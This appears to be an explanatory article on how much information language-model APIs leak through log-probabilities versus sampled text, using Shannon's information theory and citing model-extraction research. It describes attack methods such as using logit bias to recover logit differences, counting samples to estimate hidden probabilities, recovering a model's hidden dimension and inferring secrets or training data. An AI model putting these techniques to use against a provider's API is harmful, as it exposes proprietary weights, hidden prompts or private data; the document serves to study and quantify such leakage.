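# How Much Language Model APIs Leak Through Log-Probabilities and Through Sampled Text

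## What a language model computes and what its API returns

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any text it receives, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, which are numbers fixed in training, determine how it behaves. Many companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a prompt, and the company's server runs the model on it and returns a reply. Some replies also include the logarithms of some of the probabilities behind the text, which API documents call logprobs.

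Replies with log-probabilities and replies with only sampled text both leak information about the model. Model extraction is the deliberate use of that information to learn a model's weights, design or behaviour. A reply with log-probabilities leaks at least as much as the same reply without them, since the caller can ignore the numbers. How much more it leaks depends on what the model computes at each step and how much of that computation the API returns.

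### From prompt to token

Take the prompt "She put the book on the". The server splits it into tokens, and the network turns the whole sequence into one list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, h. A final matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the hidden vector into one raw score per token. These scores are the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole computation in one line:

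probabilities = softmax(W · g(prompt))

Here g is the part of the network that computes the hidden vector. W has V rows and h columns, where V is the vocabulary size and h, the hidden dimension, is much smaller. The LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Every logit is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers.

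The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, "table", "shelf", "floor" and "bed", with logits 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them.

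Taking logarithms of the formula gives the log-probability, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token. With natural logarithms, "table" has a log-probability of −0.693, "shelf" has −1.386, and "floor" and "bed" each have −2.079. Dividing by 0.693 converts these figures to base 2.

The server still has to pick a token. Ordinarily it draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The server divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

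pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, "table" rises from 50% to about 73%, and "bed" falls from 12.5% to under 5%. At T = 2, the four probabilities move closer together, to roughly 37%, 26%, 18% and 18%. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, gives a permitted temperature range of 0 to 2.

Dividing by a temperature of 0 is impossible, so software treats it as a special case. vLLM, a program for running language models on one's own servers, switches to greedy sampling, which always returns the most likely token. For the book prompt, that token is "table". A second identical call would give no new information, and vLLM reports an error if a caller asks for several greedy outputs from one prompt.

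Another common setting, top_p, restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to make up a chosen share of the probability. With top_p at 0.7, the server would keep only "table" and "shelf", so "floor" and "bed" would never appear, however many samples were drawn.

After drawing a token, the server appends it to the prompt and runs the model again for the next position. A 200-token reply is therefore 200 draws from 200 different distributions, each of which depends on the tokens already drawn.

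### What can come back

An API can return four kinds of reply at any one position. The table shows each of them for the book prompt when the server sampled "shelf".

| Kind of reply | What the caller receives |
|---|---|
| Text only | shelf |
| The returned token's log-probability | shelf (−1.386) |
| Top-k log-probabilities, with k = 2 | shelf (−1.386), plus the two likeliest: table (−0.693), shelf (−1.386) |
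| Full log-probabilities | table (−0.693), shelf (−1.386), floor (−2.079), bed (−2.079) |

OpenAI's chat API can return the log-probability of each token in the message, along with those of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 20 is one in 5,000. vLLM can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary if the number requested is set to −1. When a user requests the top k, vLLM always includes the sampled token as well, so it returns k + 1 log-probabilities if that token is outside the top k. The log-probabilities available to customers vary by provider and model.

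An API may report log-probabilities from a different distribution than the one it samples from. By default, the current version of vLLM reports log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature or any other adjustment, though an operator can switch it to report the adjusted values. Under the default, at temperature 0.5, the server would sample "table" 73% of the time but report a log-probability of −0.693, which corresponds to 50%. Anyone comparing token frequencies with reported log-probabilities therefore needs to know which values the server reports.

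Some APIs also let the caller change the distribution through a setting called logit bias, which adds a number to the logits of tokens the caller chooses before the server picks one. The caller sets the number for each token, and OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 on models that support the setting. Its help page gives the example of the prompt "Once upon a" with a bias of −100 on the two tokens for "time", one with a leading space and one without. The model then has to finish the phrase some other way, though it can still produce the word with different capitalisation or from smaller tokens.

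Adding a bias of 1.386 to the logit of "floor" raises its exponential from 1 to 4 and the total from 8 to 11. "Table" and "floor" now have probabilities of 4/11 each, "shelf" has 2/11 and "bed" has 1/11. The tokens without a bias become less likely but keep their relative probabilities, so "table" is still twice as likely as "shelf". A bias of 100 would multiply the exponential by about 10⁴³ and make "floor" almost certain. Developers use the setting to ban or encourage words, but an attacker can use it to change a logit inside the model by an exactly known amount.

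### Measuring information in bits

The standard unit for comparing these replies comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). The paper is about telegraphs, telephones and similar systems, but its mathematics applies unchanged to tokens because it treats a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and ignores what the message means.

The surprisal of a single outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The logprob an API reports is the same quantity, except for the sign and the base of the logarithm.

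Entropy is the average surprisal of a draw, each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the book example, the surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Shannon used the same four probabilities for a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D, which he encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The code lengths match the surprisals, so a long message takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, the fewest any code can achieve.

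Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and 100,000 give 16.6, the maximum for a single draw from a vocabulary of that size. Entropy rises with temperature. The book prompt has none at T = 0, where the outcome is fixed, about 1.19 bits at T = 0.5, and about 1.94 bits at T = 2.

Neither quantity measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another. To measure that, Shannon considered a noisy line. A sender transmits 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips 1 in 100 of them. The line carries less than 990 bits per second, even though 990 digits arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise made the output independent of the input, half the digits would still match by chance. Subtracting the errors would then give a rate of 500 bits per second,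 although the line would be carrying no information.

The right correction is the uncertainty that remains after the signal has arrived. Write H(x) for the entropy of what the sender sent, and H(x|y) for its average entropy once the receiver has seen y. The information that gets through is

I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

Later writers called this mutual information. On the line with 1% errors, H(x|y) is 0.081 bits per digit, so about 919 bits per second arrive. On the useless line, the remaining uncertainty is one bit per digit, so the rate is zero. Shannon interpreted the second form of the equation as the amount received minus the part due to noise.

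For an API, x is an unknown fact about the model and y is the reply. When the reply is sampled text, the random draw acts as the noise, so a token's surprisal does not measure how much the token reveals about the model.

### What an extractor is after

Research on stealing models through commercial APIs goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). They attacked classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, on prediction services from Amazon, BigML and others. Those services returned a high-precision confidence value with each class label, which was enough to solve for the model. In a logistic regression with d input features, the confidence that an input x belongs to a class is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the d weights w and the constant β are unknown. Inverting this function turns each reply into one linear equation in the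 d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can recover the model with d + 1 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon accounts to stand in for a victim's, then extracted copies that matched them on every tested input, using 650 queries in one case and 1,485 in another. Without the confidence values, attacks that used only the labels still produced copies that agreed on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries for some model types. This was the earliest comparison of attacks with and without numerical scores, but it does not transfer directly to language models. Carlini and colleagues note that even later attacks, which recovered whole networks of a simpler kind, cannot handle a production language model's size, token inputs, attention layers or limited output precision.

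*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two goals that people may have when they extract a model. They may want accuracy, meaning that the copy gives correct answers on a task as often as the original does, or fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answers as the original, including the mistakes. If the original mislabels 5% of images, a faithful copy mislabels the same 5%, while a copy built for accuracy would do better to get them right. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who is looking for inputs that fool the original and wants to test them on a copy first.

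Jagielski and colleagues measure a copy's degree of fidelity over a chosen range of inputs, and call it "functionally equivalent" only if it matches the original model on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for that stricter standard. To meet it, a copy of a language model must match the original's whole distribution over next tokens after every prompt.

For many networks, no API reply could reveal the exact weights, because different weights can produce identical behavior. In a network of ReLU units (a common and very simple type of artificial neuron), doubling all the weights and the bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Even recovering a functionally equivalent network can be impractical. Jagielski and colleagues construct small two-layer networks that output zero almost everywhere, so an attacker must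 search for the rare inputs that give a nonzero output. With 256 possible values per input feature and four features that matter, the search takes on the order of 4 billion queries, even though the attacker sees the logits. But this is a worst case, built to be hard, and we can infer little from it about how hard a typical trained network is to extract.

An extractor may also want much less than a copy of the model. One such target is the hidden dimension, a single integer that Carlini and colleagues recovered for several OpenAI models whose size the company had not disclosed. Extractors can also target training data or valuable prompts, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) covers these attacks alongside those that copy a model's behaviour.

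These targets range from the hidden dimension, which a few bits can settle, to the weights of a large model, which run to billions of numbers. A reply that reveals nearly all of one target may therefore reveal very little of another. Carlini and colleagues measure both the tokens an attack sends and receives, which determine its price, and the time it takes, which depends on how many queries the provider allows in a given period. These measures can diverge. OpenAI's chat API will generate up to 128 completions for one prompt in a single call and charges for the tokens in all of them, so 128 samples of the next token take one call but at least 128 tokens. Comparing how much log-probabilities and text leak requires specifying what the bits are about (the weights, one fact about the design, the behaviour on some task, a hidden prompt) and whether to count them per call, per token or per dollar.

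## Why a token's surprisal is not what it reveals about the model

Suppose a caller sends the book prompt and gets back "shelf" with a log-probability of −1.386, which is a surprisal of 2 bits. Those 2 bits measure how unexpected "shelf" was to someone who already knew the model's probabilities, and that person learns nothing about the model from seeing one more token. An attacker doesn't know the probabilities, so the surprisal doesn't measure how much the attacker learns about the model either.

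Surprisal does measure information about the text, and research on human reading uses it this way. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) explains that a word's surprisal equals how much the word shifts a reader's beliefs about which utterance is under way. Reading "shelf" rules out continuations that made up three quarters of the probability, so the reader gains 2 bits of information about the sentence.

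Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* defines surprise as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. Television static shows how this differs from surprisal. When static first fills the screen, the viewer realises that something has broken, which is a large change of belief. Every later frame is just as hard to predict pixel by pixel, so its surprisal stays high, but it changes no belief that the viewer cares about. The paper adds that an observation can be very improbable under two hypotheses and still provide almost no evidence about which is right.

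Suppose an attacker asks a language model for a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and every model the attacker has in mind would pick each number with equal probability. Each answer then has a surprisal of about 10 bits, but the attacker learns nothing about which model is replying, however many answers they collect.

### From model to distribution to token

Write M for the model, which the attacker doesn't know, P for the probabilities that M computes after one fixed prompt, and X for the token that the server draws from P. These form a chain:

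M → P → X

The model fixes the distribution, and the distribution together with a random number fixes the token. To put the attacker's ignorance into bits, we imagine a list of candidate models with a probability for each. H(M) is the entropy of that list, and Shannon's formula for the noisy line gives the information a token carries about the model:

I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M|X)

This form is awkward when the candidates have billions of weights. Shannon's second form is easier to use, and it follows from the two ways of adding up the joint entropy of the model and the token. One can start with the model and add what is still uncertain about the token, or start with the token and add what is still uncertain about the model:

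H(M) + H(X|M) = H(X) + H(M|X)

Moving one term to each side gives

I(M; X) = H(X) − H(X|M)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the attacker's forecast of the token, which is the average of all the candidate models' distributions. H(X|M) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows which model is running. This remaining entropy is sampling noise, because the server draws the token at random.

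The average of the surprisals that an API reports estimates the entropy of the model's distribution. Averaging that entropy over the candidates gives H(X|M), so surprisal measures the term that the formula subtracts.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the same rearrangement for a closely related problem, active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled so that it learns as much as possible from each label. An extractor choosing prompts is in much the same position. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the best question is one where the learner is unsure of the answer overall but each candidate model is confident in its own answer, which means the candidates must disagree. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, picks the question with the most uncertain answer. It works when the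 noise is the same everywhere, but in classification it can keep returning to examples whose labels are close to coin flips. An extractor who looked for high-surprisal replies would make the same mistake.

### Two candidate models

Suppose the attacker knows the target is either model A or model B and considers them equally likely. After a certain prompt, A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, while B gives 0.5 to each. The attacker's forecast is the average, 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. For someone who knew which model was running, the entropy would be 0.47 bits for A and 1 bit for B, an average of 0.73. The sampled token therefore carries 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits about which model is running.

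Full log-probabilities let the caller distinguish A from B immediately. The caller sees −0.105 and −2.303 under A, or −0.693 twice under B. This provides the full 1 bit, nearly seven times as much information as the token does.

The same split holds for each possible token, and not only on average. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* writes the surprisal of an observation as the sum of two parts: the observer's change of belief about the hidden cause, and the uncertainty that would remain even with the updated beliefs. For the two models the figures, in bits, are:

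| Token | Attacker's surprisal | Change of belief about the model | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| no | 1.74 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

A "no" raises the attacker's confidence in B from 50% to 83%, while a "yes" raises confidence in A only to 64%. In both cases, most of the surprisal is noise.

An unsurprising token can also come with a large leak. If the API returns "yes" with its log-probability of −0.105, the attacker knows that the model is A. The log-probability reveals a full bit about the model, even though the token's surprisal is only 0.15 bits, the lowest possible in this example.

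An attacker who sees only text can learn more by repeating the prompt, though each repeat adds a little less than the one before. Two independent samples carry 0.27 bits, slightly less than twice the 0.147 bits from one, because their information partly overlaps. Ten samples carry 0.76 bits, and an attacker who guesses the likelier model from them is right about 94% of the time. To reduce the error to 1%, the attacker can keep a running score, adding 0.85 bits in favour of A for each "yes" and 2.32 bits in favour of B for each "no", and stop sampling when one model leads by 6.6 bits. This takes roughly a dozen samples on average, whereas an attacker with log-probabilities needs only one reply.

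### Why log-probabilities never leak less than the token

The two-model example has a gap in favour of log-probabilities, and a general result called the data processing inequality guarantees that the gap can never go the other way. It holds that no processing of a signal, random or not, can add information about the signal's source. Xie, in lecture notes for a course on information theory at Duke University, proves it with the chain rule, which splits the information in two observations into the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. For a caller who sees both P and X, there are two ways to make the split:

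I(M; P, X) = I(M; P) + I(M; X|P)

I(M; P, X) = I(M; X) + I(M; P|X)

Once the caller knows P, the only thing left to learn from X is the outcome of the server's random draw, which has nothing to do with the model. So I(M; X|P) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(M; P) = I(M; X) + I(M; P|X)

Mutual information is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as I(M; X). Full log-probabilities therefore leak at least as much about the model as one sampled token, and a token returned with them adds no further information. The last term is the difference between the two leaks, which is 0.85 bits in the two-model example.

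The step that sets I(M; X|P) to zero assumes that P determines the sampling distribution. This assumption still holds if the server reports log-probabilities from before it applies the temperature, as long as the caller knows the temperature. If the operator secretly bans some tokens but reports the unaltered log-probabilities, the sampled text can reveal something about the service that the log-probabilities don't. Even then, a reply that contains both leaks at least as much as the text alone.

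Log-probabilities leak no more than a sampled token when they add nothing once the token is known. This can happen when all the candidate models compute the same distribution at that prompt, so both kinds of reply carry zero bits. It can also happen when each possible token fits only one distribution. If model A picked "red" or "blue" with even odds, and model B picked "green" or "grey" with even odds, a single token would identify the model. The token would still have 1 bit of surprisal for someone who knew the model, yet the text would leak as much as the log-probabilities. Sampling noise reduces what the attacker learns only when the candidates' likely tokens overlap. With real language models they nearly always do, because softmax gives every token some probability.

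### Temperature 0

At temperature 0 the server always returns the most likely token, so someone who knew the model could predict the reply exactly. H(X|M) is then zero, provided the server computes the same numbers every time, and the formula reduces to I(M; X) = H(X). All the information in the reply is about the model, but the amount depends on how uncertain the attacker was beforehand, and may be small. An attacker who is 95% sure that the top token is "table", and otherwise expects "shelf", learns 0.29 bits on average from seeing the reply.

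Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes sampling noise, but it can also remove the information that distinguishes two models, because it reveals only which token is most likely. Repeated samples at temperature 1 gradually reveal how much more likely that token is. Suppose model B instead gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At temperature 0, A and B both answer "yes", so the text can't distinguish them, however many times the attacker asks. At temperature 1, each sample carries 0.09 bits about which model produced it, so an attacker with enough samples could tell them apart. If B gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6, the greedy replies differ, and a single reply carries the full bit, compared with 0.21 bits for a sample at temperature 1.

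An attacker who can set a logit bias can get around this by raising the logit for "no" until it overtakes "yes". The bias at which the greedy reply changes gives the difference between the two original logits. Carlini and colleagues used this idea in their attacks that don't require log-probabilities.

At temperature 0, sampled text reveals as much as log-probabilities only if the server reports the distribution that temperature 0 produces, which puts all the probability on one token. A server that reports raw values, as vLLM does by default, still returns 0.9 and 0.1 for A, or their logarithms, while always choosing "yes".

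### How many bits a reply could hold

A reply that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits of information about anything. For a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 16.6 bits. Carlini and colleagues divide the number of bits in a set of logits by this maximum to find the smallest number of text-only queries that could recover the logits. A token carries the full 16.6 bits only if the model chooses it without randomness and the attacker beforehand considers all 100,000 tokens equally likely, which no attacker would after a prompt like "She put the book on the".

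A full vector of 100,000 log-probabilities, at 16 bits per entry, holds 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes. That is about 96,000 times the ceiling for a token, but most of those bits are redundant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that most modern language models can output only vectors from a small linear subspace, because they compute every logit from the same h numbers. An attacker who has mapped the subspace can work out the whole vector from h coordinates. With h = 4,096 and 16 bits per coordinate, the vector holds about 65,000 bits, which is still nearly 4,000 times the ceiling for a token.

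The remaining 1.5 million bits describe the final matrix W until the attacker has mapped the subspace, and only then become redundant. W has 100,000 × 4,096 entries, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each, the same number as in 4,096 full vectors.

### Why a ceiling is not a leak

An attacker may learn less from a reply than these ceilings allow, because the information gained is limited by the attacker's prior uncertainty as well as by the reply's length. The attacker with two candidate models learned only 1 bit from the vector, however many digits the API returned, because only two vectors were possible.

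Real attackers already know English, and they can run an open-weight model on the same prompt to roughly estimate the distribution. The lower bound on queries that Carlini and colleagues derive doesn't account for this knowledge. They assume that the logits are independent and spread evenly over a range, which they call their main unrealistic assumption, and suggest that a bell-like distribution with few extreme values would be more realistic. The correction can be large. If the range is 100 wide but the attacker can already predict each logit to within a window 2 wide, the attacker has 5.6 bits of each logit before sending a query, which is about a third of the most that a 16-bit entry could reveal.

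Replies also become more redundant as queries accumulate, because together they cannot reveal more information about a model than it contains. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains at most 112 billion bits, and fewer of those matter because different weights can produce the same behaviour. At the maximum rates, extracting 112 billion bits would take 6.7 billion tokens of text, or 1.7 million full vectors once the subspace is known. An actual attack would need far more, if it were possible at all.

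Some of the rest is numerical noise. Servers do their arithmetic at limited precision, so the last digits of a log-probability may depend more on rounding than on the weights. If the last 6 of 16 bits were rounding error, the most the full vector could reveal would fall from 1.6 million bits to 1 million. But rounding does not necessarily protect a particular secret. When Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights at 8 bits and then at 4 bits, instead of the usual 16, their attack found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

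Mutual information also counts everything that an attacker with unlimited computing power could infer, including things that no one knows how to work out. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, their attack recovers W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Companies often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, and only one choice of that matrix should turn the recovered values into such numbers. In principle, the attacker therefore has enough information to find W almost exactly. But finding it means solving an integer problem that is NP-hard in general, and a class of encryption systems relies on similar problems being hard. For the layers before W, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious method.

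### The whole model and the one fact

An attacker may want only one fact T about the unknown system, such as the hidden dimension, or a hidden prompt if we count the prompt as part of the system. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) defines a leak as the mutual information I(Z; T) between the observable reply Z and one target property T.

A reply therefore cannot carry more bits about T than it carries about the system as a whole, and no number of replies can carry more than H(T). A two-digit secret has 100 possible values, or 6.64 bits. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to recover short strings of digits from text written by models that had the digits in context. In the best case, the uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 6.64 bits to 2.06 for Anthropic's Opus and to 0.54 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's text alone leaked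 6.1 bits, so log-probabilities could have added at most 0.54 bits about the secret, even though each full vector can hold more than a million bits.

Text may not be sufficient even for a small target, because everything else about the model now acts as noise. The formula becomes I(T; X) = H(X) − H(X|T), and someone who knows T but not the rest of the model is more uncertain about X than someone who knows M. Houlsby and colleagues handle this by dividing a model's parameters into those of interest and "nuisance" parameters, then averaging over the nuisance ones. Even full log-probabilities can then be nearly useless on their own. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody could identify the hidden dimension of Pythia 1.4B, an open model, from fewer than 2,048 of its logit vectors, 2,048 being the hidden dimension itself. Each vector contains many numbers but is consistent with almost any hidden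 dimension.

Slightly more than 2,048 vectors, combined, are enough to answer the question. Observations can reveal more together than separately, as Xie shows with two independent coin tosses. Neither toss gives any information about the other, but if you already know the total number of heads, one toss gives an average of half a bit about the other.

This limits how far a figure in bits per query can take us. For a target with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a minimum number of queries N for an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong:

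N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z; T)

If a hidden prompt has 50 tokens and every 50-token string is equally likely, log₂ K is about 830 bits. With ε at 10%, the attacker needs at least 746 bits, which takes 746 queries if each reveals 1 bit, or 45 if each reveals the one-token maximum of 16.6 bits. Real prompts are far more predictable than random strings, so the attacker actually needs fewer bits.

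The formula assumes that replies are independent once T is fixed. That fails for the hidden dimension, because all the vectors come from the same matrix and how much the 2,049th vector reveals depends on having the others. Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler bound, log₂(1/ε) / I(Z; T), and apply it to yes-or-no targets too, where it can't hold in general. For the two models above, it would require at least 6.6 queries with log-probabilities to reduce the error to 1%, but one query reduces it to zero. The version with K is safer.

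A learner can also gain a lot of information about a model without getting better at the predictions it needs to make. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. A learner wants to predict an unknown smooth function between 0 and 1, but takes measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², where M is a large number. As M grows, the information gained about the function as a whole goes to infinity, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 goes to zero. They note that neural networks often have a lot of redundancy in their parameters, so learning about the parameters need not improve predictions on the inputs of interest. For example, a million log-probabilities on Finnish poetry may be of little use to someone copying a model to answer tax questions.

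An average number of bits may also be the wrong measure. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information suits a channel that is used many times, but can mislead when an attacker sees only one or a few outputs. Suppose a hidden prompt contains a random 64-bit key. One service reveals the whole key in one reply out of eight and nothing in the others, while another reveals only the first 8 bits in every reply. Both leak 8 bits per reply on average, but an attacker with one reply and one guess finds the key at least 12.5% of the time with the first service and has a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance with the second.

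An alternative measure, min-entropy leakage, compares the attacker's chance of guessing correctly before and after the reply. With the two models, the chance is 50% beforehand, 70% after one sampled token and 100% after the log-probabilities. The leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later chance to the earlier one, which is 0.49 for the token and 1 for the log-probabilities. For the same models and replies, the advantage of log-probabilities is therefore about twofold under this measure, down from nearly sevenfold.

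Both measures belong to a larger family. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes the attacker's goal with a gain function, which assigns a payoff to each action for each possible value of the secret. One gain function rewards only a correct guess on the first try. Shannon entropy corresponds to an attacker who must give a probability distribution and scores higher the closer that distribution is to the truth. The choice of gain function changes the size of a leak, but *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a theorem that the maximum min-entropy leakage over all the attacker's possible starting beliefs is an upper limit for every gain function. For one token, that limit is again at most log₂ V, or 16.6 bits.

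### When a call returns 1,000 tokens

So far each reply has covered a single position, but a call can return 1,000 tokens. By the chain rule, the total information they carry about the model is what the first token carries, plus what the second adds given the first, and so on. Each ceiling is therefore 1,000 times as high for a call of that length.

| Reply, with V = 100,000 and h = 4,096 | Ceiling for one position | Ceiling for 1,000 positions |
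|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 16.6 bits | 16,600 bits |
| Full log-probabilities, subspace unknown | 1.6 million bits | 1.6 billion bits |
| Full log-probabilities, subspace known | about 65,000 bits | about 65 million bits |

Comparing replies of different lengths can produce almost any ratio from this table. With the subspace known, the ceilings for 1,000 tokens of text and for the log-probabilities at one position differ by a factor of only 4. But an API that returns log-probabilities usually returns them for every token it generates, so the comparison should use replies of equal length. The ceilings then differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, both per call and per token.

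When an attacker only wants to learn something small, such as which of two models is answering, a longer text sample can make up for the lack of log-probabilities. Suppose every position in a reply separated models A and B as well as the yes-or-no prompt did. Ten tokens of text would carry 0.76 bits about which model wrote them, and 1,000 would leave no practical doubt. Log-probabilities would identify the model at the first position, but the attacker pays for one call either way, and the other 999 positions would add nothing. When the target is as large as the model's weights, 1,000 positions still leave far more to learn, so log-probabilities keep their advantage.

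In practice, positions in a text differ widely, and many are almost fully predictable. After "the United States of", one candidate model might give "America" a probability of 0.999 and another 0.99. A sampled token then carries only about 0.003 bits about which candidate is running, because both will almost certainly produce "America". The log-probability of that token carries the full bit needed to tell them apart. The ratio is more than 300, compared with 7 for the yes-or-no prompt, so log-probabilities have their largest relative advantage over sampled text where the text is most predictable. Even so, 1,000 such sampled tokens would be good evidence, because one model would depart from the expected token about once and the other about ten times.

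A long reply also includes positions that the attacker did not choose. Under Houlsby and colleagues' rule, the useful prompts are those where the candidates disagree, and free generation does not select for them. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* shows how much the prompt can matter. In its tests, requests such as "generate a list of N-digit numbers" accounted for most of the leakage, apparently because the digits in context skewed what should have been random choices. Open-ended and multi-turn prompts leaked almost nothing about the secret.

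## Recovering probabilities when the API hides them

An API that returns only text still samples that text from the model's probabilities, so a caller can estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each reply appears. If the API also accepts a logit bias, the caller can use a much faster method.

### Estimating a probability by counting

Suppose a caller draws n tokens after the same prompt, and a token whose true probability is p comes up c times. The natural estimate of p is c/n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives the error as a share of the probability itself:

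relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

For a token with p = 0.5, 100 draws bring the relative error down to 10%. For p = 0.01, the same accuracy takes 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 draws, or 78 calls to an API that returns 128 completions at a time. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to 1% for p = 0.01 takes 100 times as many, or 990,000.

Rare tokens take far more draws to estimate. A one-in-a-million token takes about 100 million draws for a relative error of 10%. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, since the probabilities add up to 1 and at most 100 of the 100,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or above.

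Taking logarithms causes a further problem. A token with p = 0.01 fails to appear in 100 draws about 37% of the time, which makes its estimated probability zero and the logarithm minus infinity. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes counting samples to test whether a particular model wrote a text when the API hides log-probabilities, as the APIs for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did at the time. The test averages the logarithm of the estimated probability over the whole text, so one token missing from the samples would make the average minus infinity.

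Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, face the same difficulty when they test whether a text was in a model's training data. They estimate each word's probability from 100 samples on open models, but from only 10 on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, to limit cost. With so few samples, most exact counts are at or near zero, so they add a small constant before taking the logarithm and give partial credit for samples that are close in meaning to the target word. The credit is exp((s − 1)/τ), where s is the similarity of the two words (1 if they are identical) and τ sets how quickly the credit falls as similarity decreases. With τ at 0.1, a word with a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.14 of a match.

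This smoothing makes the estimates steadier, but they no longer measure the word's own probability. If a model strongly prefers "couch", then "sofa" gets a high score too, even if the model almost never writes it. Partial credit also doesn't always improve results. When Niu and colleagues ran two versions of an earlier method with 100 samples per word, the version that counted only exact matches was better on average at picking out training texts than the one that scored similarity.

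### Why each draw adds less than the last

Clarke and Barron (1990) analysed in detail how the information from repeated draws grows. For a distribution with k free parameters, n independent draws carry about

(k/2) log₂ n

bits about those parameters, plus a constant that doesn't depend on n. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, trace an early version of the result to Ibragimov and Hasminskii. It holds when the distribution changes smoothly with its parameters and the parameters lie within a bounded range.

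The formula follows from the square root in the sampling error. After n draws, the caller knows each parameter to within an error proportional to 1/√n, so the number of values the caller can tell apart for each parameter grows in proportion to √n. The logarithm of √n is half the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the number of draws adds half a bit per parameter, or k/2 bits for all k parameters. Going from a million draws to two million adds as many bits as going from 100 to 200.

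The caller also learns less from each successive draw. *Information theory and superefficiency* (Barron and Hengartner, 1998) gives the error of an efficient forecast after n draws as k/(2n) nats, measured as the extra surprisal compared with the true probabilities. This is also how much the caller can still learn from the next draw, about 0.72k/n bits. Because this amount shrinks as 1/n, the total over many draws grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

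If a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and an attacker considers every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 equally likely, the first draw gives 0.28 bits of information about that probability. A hundred draws give about 2.7 bits in total, 10,000 give 6.0, and a million give 9.4. Reaching 10 bits would take about 2.4 million draws, while a log-probability reported to a few decimal places would provide as much in one reply.

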